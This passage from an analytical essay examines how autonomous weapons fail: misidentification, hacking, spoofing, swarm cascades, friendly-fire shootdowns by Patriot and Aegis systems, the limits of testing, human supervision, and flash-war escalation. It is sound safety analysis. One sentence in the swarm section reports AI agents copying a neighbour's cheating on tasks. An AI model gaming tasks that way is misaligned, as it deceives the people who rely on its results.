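A weapon can also apply its targeting rules correctly and still attack something it should have left alone. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles towards the American battleship *Missouri*. The battleship released chaff, a cloud of metal strips meant to confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode. It treated the chaff as a target and fired, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. The chaff's radar returns fitted the gun's target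 profile, which took no account of what the friendly ship behind the chaff was doing.

Machine learning might prevent that mistake, but a weapon that recognises objects correctly can still attack the wrong target. For example, a drone may correctly identify a military truck that is carrying wounded soldiers. A person could perhaps work out that the wounded are aboard from the way the truck is moving or from a radio report, but a program that only recognises trucks could not.

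These errors tend to be isolated because circumstances differ from one target to the next. A ceasefire is an exception. If two governments agree to stop fighting at noon, every enemy tank is a wrong target from then on, and all the weapons that are out of contact will make the same error simultaneously.

### Failures an enemy can cause

An enemy who breaks into a weapon's software could in principle disable it, change what it attacks, or turn it on its owners. There seems to be no public record of anyone doing this to an autonomous weapon in combat. The nearest well-documented cases involve civilian machines. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took remote control of a Jeep on an American motorway and disabled its transmission. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles because they all had the same weakness. Removing the antenna, as Russia apparently did with the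 Molniya drones, prevents this kind of remote attack during flight. But the operators then can't call the drone back, and someone could still tamper with the software before launch.

An enemy can send a weapon that uses satellite navigation off course without hacking into it. The satellite signals are weak, so a stronger transmitter on the ground can drown them out or replace them with false ones. On the night of 25 November 2024, Russia launched 188 drones at Ukraine. Ukraine's air force said that it shot down 76 and lost track of 95, probably because of electronic warfare, and that five more headed towards Belarus, Russia's ally. Most of these drones were flying to coordinates that people had chosen, so they were not autonomous weapons in the sense used here. But an autonomous weapon that relies on satellite navigation to stay inside its permitted area could leave that area in the same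 way.

An enemy can deceive cameras too. Russia has laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that image-recognition software has trouble recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Researchers had long known of such weaknesses. In 2017 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 3D-printed a plastic turtle with a pattern that made a leading image classifier identify it as a rifle from almost any angle. Using tyres is simpler because it requires only a guess about which features such programs use, rather than detailed work on a particular program.

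An enemy can exploit a program that always reacts in the same way, even without deceiving or altering it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, once had engineers spend six days teaching a robot to detect approaching marines. Eight marines then tried to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded, because the robot had learned to detect people walking. The marines only made the robot miss its targets. An enemy could do more harm by provoking an attack, for example by getting a drone that fires on active radars to fire on one beside a hospital.

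The Zaporizhzhia wreckage suggests how an enemy might discover such habits. Some of the Russian drones did not explode, and the Ukrainians who recovered them say they could read the list of targets. An enemy with that list knows what to hide and what to build as a decoy. Encryption would make the list harder to read, but weapons designed to crash into their targets will regularly leave copies of their software in enemy hands. A trick that works on one weapon will work on every similar one until the owner changes the program.

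### Lost links and swarms

Losing the radio link is most serious when something else also fails. On 2 August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost contact with its operators in Maryland, and a software fault kept it from turning back automatically, as it should have. It flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before the operators regained control. Jamming can cut the link to every weapon in range at once, and armies in Ukraine jam constantly. Designers therefore have to decide in advance whether a weapon that loses its link should stop, return or continue.

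Drones in a swarm share information and react to one another, so the group can behave in ways that nobody would expect from watching a single drone. The collision off California involved a very simple interaction, in which one boat stopped and another carried on. A worse failure would be a false alarm that spreads. Suppose that each drone that reports a target causes, on average, R other drones to report it too. If R is less than 1, one false report in a large swarm leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) reports in total, which is 2 if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is greater than 1, the false report can spread through the whole swarm. An operator who sees ten drones report the same target might take that as strong confirmation, although only one of them made an observation.

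This is a model, and no well-documented combat case seems to match it. The experiments in which AI agents copied a neighbour's cheating show that errors can spread between machines, but those agents were language models working on tasks, not drones looking for tanks. A designer can reduce the danger by making each drone check a target with its own sensors before attacking. Separate checks lose some of the benefit of sharing, and they don't help if all the sensors make the same mistake.

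### Which failures could become catastrophes?

A failure can do the most damage if it affects many weapons at once and they keep attacking, especially if an enemy can choose when it happens. The ranking below, from most to least dangerous, is a judgement based on these factors, because nobody has the data to calculate one.

| Failure | Weapons affected at once | What they tend to do | Can an enemy choose the moment? |
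|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Possibly all | Whatever the intruder wants | Yes |
| Misidentification by a learned system | All that meet the new conditions | Keep attacking | Sometimes |
| Exploited habits and false signals | All within reach of the trick | Usually miss, sometimes hit the wrong thing | Yes |
| Swarm interaction | One swarm | Collide, or attack together | Sometimes |
| Software faults and unplanned conditions | All that meet the trigger | Often stop or crash | If the enemy finds the trigger |
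| Right by the rules, wrong in context | Usually one | Attack once or a few times | Sometimes |
| Broken hardware | Usually one | Stop or crash | Rarely |

Hacking ranks first, despite the weakest evidence that it has happened, because an intruder could make the weapons attack their owners more thoroughly than any accident is likely to. Misidentification ranks above deliberate deception because an enemy mostly wants incoming weapons to miss, and a weapon that misses is often harmless. A learned system that misreads a new landscape will attack the wrong things even if no enemy interferes. Misidentification is also the best-documented failure in military systems, although the published figures come from tests and from software that advises people. The table has no row for lost communications because they make every failure in it harder to stop.

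The order changes when two nuclear powers are so close to war that one wrong attack could start it. A single weapon that correctly identifies a rival's warship and sinks it during such a crisis, as its rules allow, would move from near the bottom of the table to the top.

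## Can testing, discipline or a human supervisor make failure tolerable?

Engineers and commanders can do a lot to prevent these failures by testing a weapon, training its crew to be careful, and assigning someone to stop it when it goes wrong. If these precautions worked well enough, there would be little need to limit the weapon's autonomy. Nuclear plants, submarines and air-defence batteries have depended on the same precautions for decades, so there is a record to judge them by.

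### Why careful people still have accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the most pessimistic view after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Scharre retells the accident from Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left one of their valves closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut down but stayed hot, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam but stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the cleanup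 cost about $1 billion.

Each of these faults was small, and someone could have prevented it. Perrow was concerned with how they combined, which he traced to two properties of the plant. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the parts can affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one failure passes to the next part too fast for anyone to step in. Perrow held that a system with both properties will have a serious accident sooner or later, however careful its operators are. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design, although they may be rare.

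Perrow, like UNIDIR, warned that backups can cause accidents. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Scharre thinks autonomous weapons fit Perrow's description well. Their software is complex, and when no one has to approve the next attack, one mistake can follow another without interruption.

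### Can discipline prevent them?

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work but seldom have disasters, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They found technical experts who worried constantly about failure, checked one another's work and learned from near misses. People on the spot also had the authority to act. For example, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing. The researchers concluded that an organisation with these habits can avoid the accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

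Their best case is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, created after the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the Navy thinks happened. The *Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. Inspectors had tested 145 of them during its last overhaul and found 14 percent to be substandard, so more than 400 bad joints may have gone to sea. At least one probably gave way, starting a chain of failures like those Perrow describes. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice probably blocked the pipes that should have blown the water out of the ballast tanks.

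SUBSAFE covers only the watertight hull and the equipment a submarine needs to recover from flooding. Anyone who works on these parts must leave a signed record of the materials, the work and the tests. If the record is missing, the Navy won't certify the submarine, no matter how good the work was. Separate organisations set the technical standards, manage construction and audit the results. In annual training, staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, and trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened.

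Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. At the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 in the programme's first 40 years. Better submarines may explain part of the improvement, but luck can't explain much of it. In the mid-1980s, reviewers found that people had grown complacent from past success and begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy tightened the rules again, and NAVSEA, the command that runs SUBSAFE, reports that no certified submarine has been lost.

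### What both theories leave out

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both sides are wrong about what makes a system safe. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues point out that Perrow placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone technologies, although airliners have a remarkably low accident rate and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. He rated mining as much simpler, but it has historically been very dangerous. He also treated complexity and coupling as fixed features of an industry, when engineers can often choose how much of each to build in. Adding backups is among the least effective ways to make a system safer. Engineers can instead remove a hazard, simplify the design or separate its parts. They can also limit the damage from an accident without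 knowing what will cause it, as they do by equipping ships with lifeboats.

Leveson and colleagues are just as critical of the high-reliability researchers, who chose organisations because they were safe and then credited the safety to their habits. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft. The aircraft carriers were operating in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Both the technology and the work had changed slowly for decades. Leveson and colleagues call SUBSAFE the only organisation they know that has clearly succeeded in putting safety first. They think its narrow purpose made this possible, because preventing flooding rarely conflicts with a submarine's mission.

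They also distinguish reliability, meaning that each part does what its specification requires, from safety. The Mars Polar Lander was lost in 1999 although none of its parts had failed. Its legs produced a normal burst of electrical noise as they unfolded, and the software, as specified, treated that signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. A weapon can pass every test of its specification and still have the same kind of accident.

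Perrow's theory implies that a fast, complex autonomous weapon will eventually attack the wrong target, whoever operates it, and that the most dangerous of these weapons may not be worth having. High-reliability theory offers more reason to trust experienced crews with familiar equipment, but little reason to trust new software used by people who are new to it. Leveson's approach implies that the risk depends on the weapon's design, including the limits that its designers and users enforce.

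Leveson's view fits the record best, because it can account for both the loss of the *Thresher* and the 40 years after it. But it makes SUBSAFE a poor model for a weapon's whole behaviour, because preventing accidents can conflict with the mission. For example, a gun that never fires will never hit friendly forces, but it won't stop an incoming missile. A programme like SUBSAFE might work for a few functions that almost never conflict with the mission, such as the switch that turns the weapon off.

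### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the main task of the Patriot missile system was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. Its crews had no orders to attack aircraft, but the system shot down two from its own side.

The first was a British Tornado bomber returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. (Scharre gives 24 March, but Caplin (2004), the British minister who announced the inquiry's findings, gives the earlier date.) The accident developed in several steps:

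1. The battery was working alone. According to FlightGlobal, vital parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf.
2. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF), a device that answers coded radio questions from friendly radars, had probably lost power. FlightGlobal (2004) adds that it seemed to the crew to be working.
3. The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria for such missiles were very broad, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, because they had to cover missiles from around the world.
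4. The operators saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF question and got no valid answer.
5. They fired in self-defence, and both men in the Tornado died.

British investigators listed "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors, using "autonomous" to mean that the battery was cut off from other units. The weapon itself was semi-autonomous, and a person approved the shot.

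Within days, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired, destroying the radar but killing no one.

After the Tornado shootdown, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they could not fire automatically. On 2 April a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile, and the operator switched the system from standby to ready to prepare for an attack. But the battery was in automatic-fire mode, which the operator had either forgotten or never known, so the switch was in effect an order to fire. A missile launched and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In Scharre's account, the reported ballistic missile did not exist and was probably the result of electromagnetic interference, and investigators never learned why the Patriot missile hit the jet. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, instead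 wrote in its public summary that the system had classified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile. The two accounts describe different faults, but in both the operators were preparing for a ballistic missile that did not exist.

Scharre reports that the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the Patriot's 11 engagements, a share that Army investigators called unacceptable. The board's summary doesn't give this percentage, but its count of nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft engaged supports it. It also counts 41,000 coalition flights, so the Patriots shot down about one flight in 20,000. The first figure is so much worse because, as with the tank-recognition program in the countryside, real targets were rare. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

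The board identified three main shortfalls. The IFF equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Air-defence units shared so little information that a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot operated largely automatically, which suited heavy missile attacks rather than a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board wanted to give them more control and to set up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

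It also judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. A commander who feared chemical warheads might have accepted the deaths of three aircrew in exchange for that protection. But the death toll was higher than it had to be, because the Pentagon already knew about the IFF problem.

### Two shootdowns with Aegis

Aegis is the system of radars, computers and missiles that defends American cruisers and destroyers. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and believed it was descending towards them. The ship's own recordings showed that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian code.

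The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress had probably led the crew to fit the data to the attack they expected. This was close to the opposite of automation bias, since a crew that believed its computer would have seen an airliner climbing. But the design did not help, because the large displays did not show altitude directly and people had to read it off smaller screens and call it out. Dulac and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as a sign that combat weakens the performance high-reliability researchers observed in peacetime.

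The crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* made a comparable mistake in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The ship was protecting the carrier *Harry S. Truman* from drones and missiles launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time, the cruiser's crew mistook two F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship missiles and fired at them. The crew of the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just in time. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The *Gettysburg* also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

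The crew had plenty of warning that the ship's equipment was unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes an IFF system that failed on and off in several ways, and repeated losses of Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The people on duty didn't know the IFF had stopped working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The crew thought all friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the rest of its group.

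Once the mistake was visible, people were slow to stop it. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the group's battle watch did not order anyone to cease fire for almost five minutes.

The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available, and that people at several levels could have prevented it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the causes as too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" from the crew, and poor cohesion across the group. It doesn't mention the equipment, a serious omission given that officials told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had since spent more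 than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

| Shootdown | The machine's part | People's part | Did a person approve the shot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, 1988 | Correct data, awkward displays | Misread its identity and altitude during a battle | Yes |
| Tornado, 2003 | Called a bomber a missile; IFF failed | Sent a battery to war without its communications; accepted the label | Yes |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Reported a missile that wasn't there | Made the system ready while it was set to fire automatically | Not knowingly |
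| F/A-18, 2024 | IFF and data network kept failing | Missed the failures, skipped procedures, misjudged the target | Yes |

No one can divide the blame into percentages, because in most of these cases the shot required both a machine failure and a human error. The Tornado's crew would probably have lived if its IFF had worked or if the operators had doubted the symbol on their screen. The *Vincennes* comes closest to a purely human error. The two Patriot cases depended most on the machine, which gave its operators a false picture and only a few minutes to question it.

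All four cases give some support to each theory. Small faults combined quickly, as Perrow would expect. But newly trained operators shot down the Tornado, and the *Gettysburg* had barely worked with its group, so these were not the practised teams that high-reliability researchers had in mind. For a weapon's buyer, the more useful finding is that much of the risk came from known defects that nobody had fixed. IFF problems contributed to shootdowns 21 years apart, even after many warnings.

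### What testing can prove

Thorough testing would have found some of these defects earlier, but it can't easily show that a weapon is safe enough. One reason is that even rare errors add up over many encounters. An error rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 100 wrong attacks in a million encounters.

Suppose a manufacturer tests a weapon n times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when np is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

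| Clean trials in a row | Failure rate it rules out, with 95% confidence | Wrong attacks in a million encounters at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | Above 1 in a million | 1 |

Running three million trials at one a minute, around the clock, would take nearly six years. A single failure would raise the number required to about 4.7 million. Combat offers far fewer trials. Even if we count all nine of the Patriot's missile engagements in 2003 as successes, its long-run miss rate against such missiles could still have been as high as 28 percent.

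A developer can run three million trials in simulation, perhaps overnight, but these measure how the software behaves in a simulated world that may not include interference between real radars. A large test set can also contain few independent trials. Three million camera images from 300 flights are mostly near-copies, so for a fault that depends on the weather or the landscape they count as closer to 300 trials than three million. If the weapon then changes, for example through a software update, the old test record is only indirect evidence about the new version.

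The rule of three is harsh because it is based only on the trial results. Engineers can also inspect the code, prove that some parts meet their specification, and test the hardest conditions first instead of waiting for them to occur. Hall, a retired US Air Force colonel who worked on autonomy for the Joint Staff, describes such a process in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (2017). The sponsor of a new American weapon has to weigh its hazards against its benefits at the outset, and safety reviewers examine it before full engineering development begins and again later. But Hall accepts that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how complex weapons will behave against an enemy who adapts.

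An enemy who knows what triggers a fault can make a rare failure common, which is the most serious problem for test statistics. Testing is good for finding common faults and comparing two weapons, but it can't set a reliable upper limit on failures in a war that the testers haven't seen.

### A person as the fail-safe

A person might still catch faults during use that testing missed. Scharre separates three jobs that people do when they operate a weapon. As essential operators, they perform a task that the weapon can't do alone, such as steering a bomb. As moral agents, they judge whether an attack is worth the harm it may cause. As fail-safes, they stop the weapon when it malfunctions or circumstances change. The officer who steered a bomb away from a Serbian church in 1999 did all three. Scharre expects machines to take over the first job in many weapons, often with better results, but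 thinks the other two are much harder to automate.

His model for dividing the work is the C-RAM, which defends bases against rockets and mortar shells. The machine tracks the incoming round and aims the gun. The operator checks that the target is real and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses the button that lets the gun fire. In Perrow's terms, this loosens the coupling. One mistaken attack can't lead straight to another, because a person has to approve each one.

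How much a human supervisor protects anyone depends on how often they catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose a weapon wrongly marks 100 harmless objects as hostile. An operator who catches 90 of these mistakes leaves ten wrong attacks, while one who has the same formal control but has learned to trust the machine, and catches only ten, leaves 90.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can turn the first operator into the second. In the best-known experiment on it in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants made a first judgement and could change it after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. The researchers varied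 how they described the adviser and measured each participant's knowledge of AI and experience with it.

People who knew the least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. People's choices also depended on how hard the task was, how confident they were in themselves and how the adviser was described.

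The experiment doesn't establish that a short introduction to AI would leave soldiers more trusting than no training at all, though it might if they behave as the participants did. Horowitz and Kahn assigned the advice at random, but not the knowledge, so people who know more about AI may differ in other ways. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, not soldiers under attack. The experiment is better evidence that trust in machines varies with experience than that any particular crew will trust them too much.

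Training alone would probably not have saved the Tornado. By The Cove's account, three minutes passed between the Patriot's false classification and the aircraft's destruction, so the operators had some time to think. But they had little information beyond that classification, because their one separate check, the IFF, had failed. The officer over Serbia had seconds, but he could see the church. A person adds most when they have information the machine did not use, and may add almost nothing when the screen shows only the machine's classification.

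People have a better record of stopping a failure after the first mistake. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft, because the conditions that killed the Tornado's crew were likely to recur. The F-16 incident supports his argument, as do training exercises in which Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft. In the war, people changed how they used the system after one loss. That change did not prevent the second loss, and the *Gettysburg* launched its second missile about a minute after the first, but two shots are far fewer than either system could have fired.

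These cases probably make human supervisors look worse than they are. A shootdown leads to an investigation, but an operator who decides not to fire on a false alarm may leave no record. Only a few such decisions have become famous, including that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed a false warning of nuclear attack in 1983. Nobody seems to have published how often air-defence crews reject a machine's mistaken target, so we can't say how good a safeguard they are.

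### What is left of the chess analogy?

In 2016 Scharre used chess to argue that people and machines work best together. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov promoted what became known as centaur chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. For some years these teams could beat both people and programs playing alone. Programs now outplay the teams, because a person who overrules the program usually chooses a worse move. Scharre partly foresaw this. He conceded in a footnote that people already added nothing when they had less than a minute per move, and he expected that limit to rise as computers improved.

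The analogy therefore undermines the argument it was meant to support, at least for the human's role as essential operator. If a program becomes better than people at recognising tanks, a person who second-guesses it on every image will probably make the results worse.

A person can be a worse judge than the machine and still be a useful check on it, so the case for a human fail-safe holds. Suppose that a program mistakes 1 harmless object in 100 for a target, and a person mistakes 1 in 10. If their errors are independent and the weapon fires only when both agree, it will attack 1 harmless object in 1,000. Chess has no equivalent safeguard because a team must make some move, whereas a weapon can often hold its fire.

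However, a person who is wrong about one harmless object in ten will probably also reject some real targets. An attack on a parked radar can usually wait, but wrongly refusing to fire at a missile seconds away from a ship may kill the crew. This is why at least 30 countries have defensive weapons with modes that fire without waiting for approval. The calculation also depends on the person's errors being independent of the program's, and they won't be if the person merely reads the program's answer off a screen.

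Another program with different sensors could also serve as the second judge and block attacks, if its makers could show that it doesn't share the first one's blind spots. A person may know things that no sensor reports, such as that a ceasefire began an hour ago, but people can also be mistaken, as the *Gettysburg*'s crew were when they wrongly believed that their aircraft had landed. Human supervision is most useful when the operator has time, a working link and a separate view of the target. The operator of a drone that hunts beyond radio range has none of these, so people can make checks only before launch.

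## Could machines drive a clash into a war before people can stop it?

Some analysts fear that two autonomous forces could escalate a clash faster than people can intervene. A weapon that has lost contact with its operator can do only as much damage as its ammunition allows, unless an enemy machine fires back. The enemy machine can then add to the damage, and each side's reply may set off another. Analysts call this a flash war, after the "flash crash" in which American stock prices briefly plunged in 2010. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* used the phrase as early as April 2015.

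### How a flash war might start

Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine a severe political crisis in which two states have deployed swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. Each swarm's software has a split second to react to signs of an attack, because a swarm that waits may be destroyed before it can fire. A sensor might then register a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, or one of the rival's drones might malfunction and swerve in a way that looks like an attack. One swarm fires, the other fires back, and the two states are fighting although nobody decided to start.

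Testing is unlikely to reveal this danger, because neither side can test its weapons against the other's. Scharre points out that competitors don't share their algorithms and have good reason not to, since an enemy who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it. Each side therefore has to test against its guess about how the rival's machines will behave.

Altmann and Sauer give a harmless civilian example. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers drove an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon up to $23.7 million. One program set its price just below the other seller's, while the other set its price about 27 percent above the first. Either rule would have been reasonable against a seller with a fixed price, but together they raised both prices in every round. The prices rose for weeks, with nobody buying the book, until one of the sellers noticed.

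### The flash crash of 2010

The flash crash was faster and much more expensive. It began on 6 May 2010 in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. Investors use it to bet on the American stock market or protect themselves against a fall. Prices were already dropping that day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned.

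In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the official report by the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC. The report says the program was instructed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". According to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, a sale of this size would normally take five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

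The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms that use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms and the market's slower middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund wanted to sell. So the high-frequency traders soon began selling too, often to one another. At one point contracts changed hands 27,000 times in 14 seconds, although the net amount bought or sold was only about 200, according to a news story reproduced in *Flash Crash report released* (2010). This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster.

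By 2:45:28 the standing offers to buy had fallen below 1 percent of their level that morning. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds, though traders could still enter and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price stabilised, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the plunge.

The fall had also spread to individual shares, because some traders were buying cheap futures and selling the matching shares. The five-second pause did not apply to those shares, and some of them kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below the shares' 2:40 prices.

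At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down roughly 10 percent for the day. Scharre writes that it lost nearly 10 percent in minutes, but the regulators' summary, which TraderPlanet reproduces, states that the main indices were already down more than 4 percent before they fell a further 5 to 6 percent. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, say the plunge lasted four and a half minutes and the recovery about fifteen.

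### Who or what caused it?

The regulators concluded that the fund's sale had set off the crash in an already nervous market, but Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that several people in the industry doubted this. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts during the decline, less than half of the more than 80,000 net sold by all investors who were selling for longer-term reasons.

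In 2015 American prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of manipulating the market on the day of the 2010 flash crash. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which made other traders' programs predict a fall. A CFTC official called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders behind the crash. But Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash, and largely supported the regulators' original explanation, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. A judge sentenced Sarao in 2020 to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) says only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash.

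The role of the high-frequency traders is the most relevant part of the dispute for weapons. In a 2011 draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues concluded that the traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the published version, they report that the traders' pattern of trading did not change when prices fell. Both findings can be true, because behaviour that is harmless on an ordinary day can do damage when everyone is selling. Nobody has had to assume that any of the programs malfunctioned to explain the crash.

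Within weeks the stock exchanges proposed automatic five-minute pauses, called circuit breakers, for individual shares whose prices moved too sharply, according to the SEC. Small flash crashes still happened afterwards. Scharre reports that a handful of circuit breakers tripped on an average trading day, and more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. The halts seem to cut runaway trading short, but they haven't stopped it from starting.

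### How far does the comparison go?

Rival armies, like rival trading firms, keep their programs secret. In both cases, the programs react to one another with incomplete information and can do so too quickly for a person to follow. An enemy could also try to trigger a harmful reaction, as prosecutors said Sarao did.

The most important difference is that every E-mini trade goes through one exchange, which can stop all the traders at once. In war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Altmann and Sauer likewise argue, more generally, that safeguards work well where some authority can enforce shared rules. The exchanges could also cancel many of the worst trades afterwards, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

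Even without a regulator to halt the fighting, either government could end an exchange of fire by not replying, as long as the other side's weapons fire only in response. But the side that stops first has to accept the damage from weapons already launched, and it has to trust that its rival's weapons will stop. Traders don't take that risk when a regulator halts the market, because their competitors have to stop too.

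Markets also have a natural brake that armies lack, because a falling price eventually attracts buyers. Markets operate every working day, so regulators can learn from many small failures, whereas hostile swarms may meet for the first time in a real crisis. But an army can order its weapons to hold fire, while a trading firm has to trade to make money, and missiles are much scarcer than electronic orders.

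### When does an exchange grow?

A simple model can show what makes an exchange of fire run away. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose that each round of fire is g times as large as the one before. If the first round has size F₀, then after n further rounds the size is:

Fₙ = F₀ × gⁿ

Suppose also that the machines complete a round every 2 seconds and people need 60 seconds to understand what is happening and intervene. Thirty rounds pass in that time. If g is 1.2, the next round is about 237 times as large as the first, while if g is 0.9, the exchange has practically died out.

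| Growth per round (g) | Size after 5 rounds (10 seconds) | Size after 30 rounds (60 seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 times the first round | 0.04 times |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 17 |
| 1.2 | 2.5 | 237 |

An automatic pause after five rounds would limit the growth to about 2.5-fold when g is 1.2. The Chicago exchange's safeguard similarly paused trading in 2010 without waiting for a person.

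The danger depends on the response rule as well as on speed. If the machines took one second per round instead of two, 60 rounds would fit into the minute. With g at 1.2, the last round would be more than 50,000 times as large as the first. With g at 0.9, faster machines would make the exchange die out sooner.

We can think of g as the chance that a weapon treats a shot as an attack worth answering, multiplied by the number of shots it fires in reply. If it answers 60 percent of shots and fires two each time, g is 1.2. Better sensors or a stricter rule about what counts as an attack might cut the 60 percent to 45, which would lower g to 0.9. So a fairly small change in the software could determine whether a stray shot leads to a battle.

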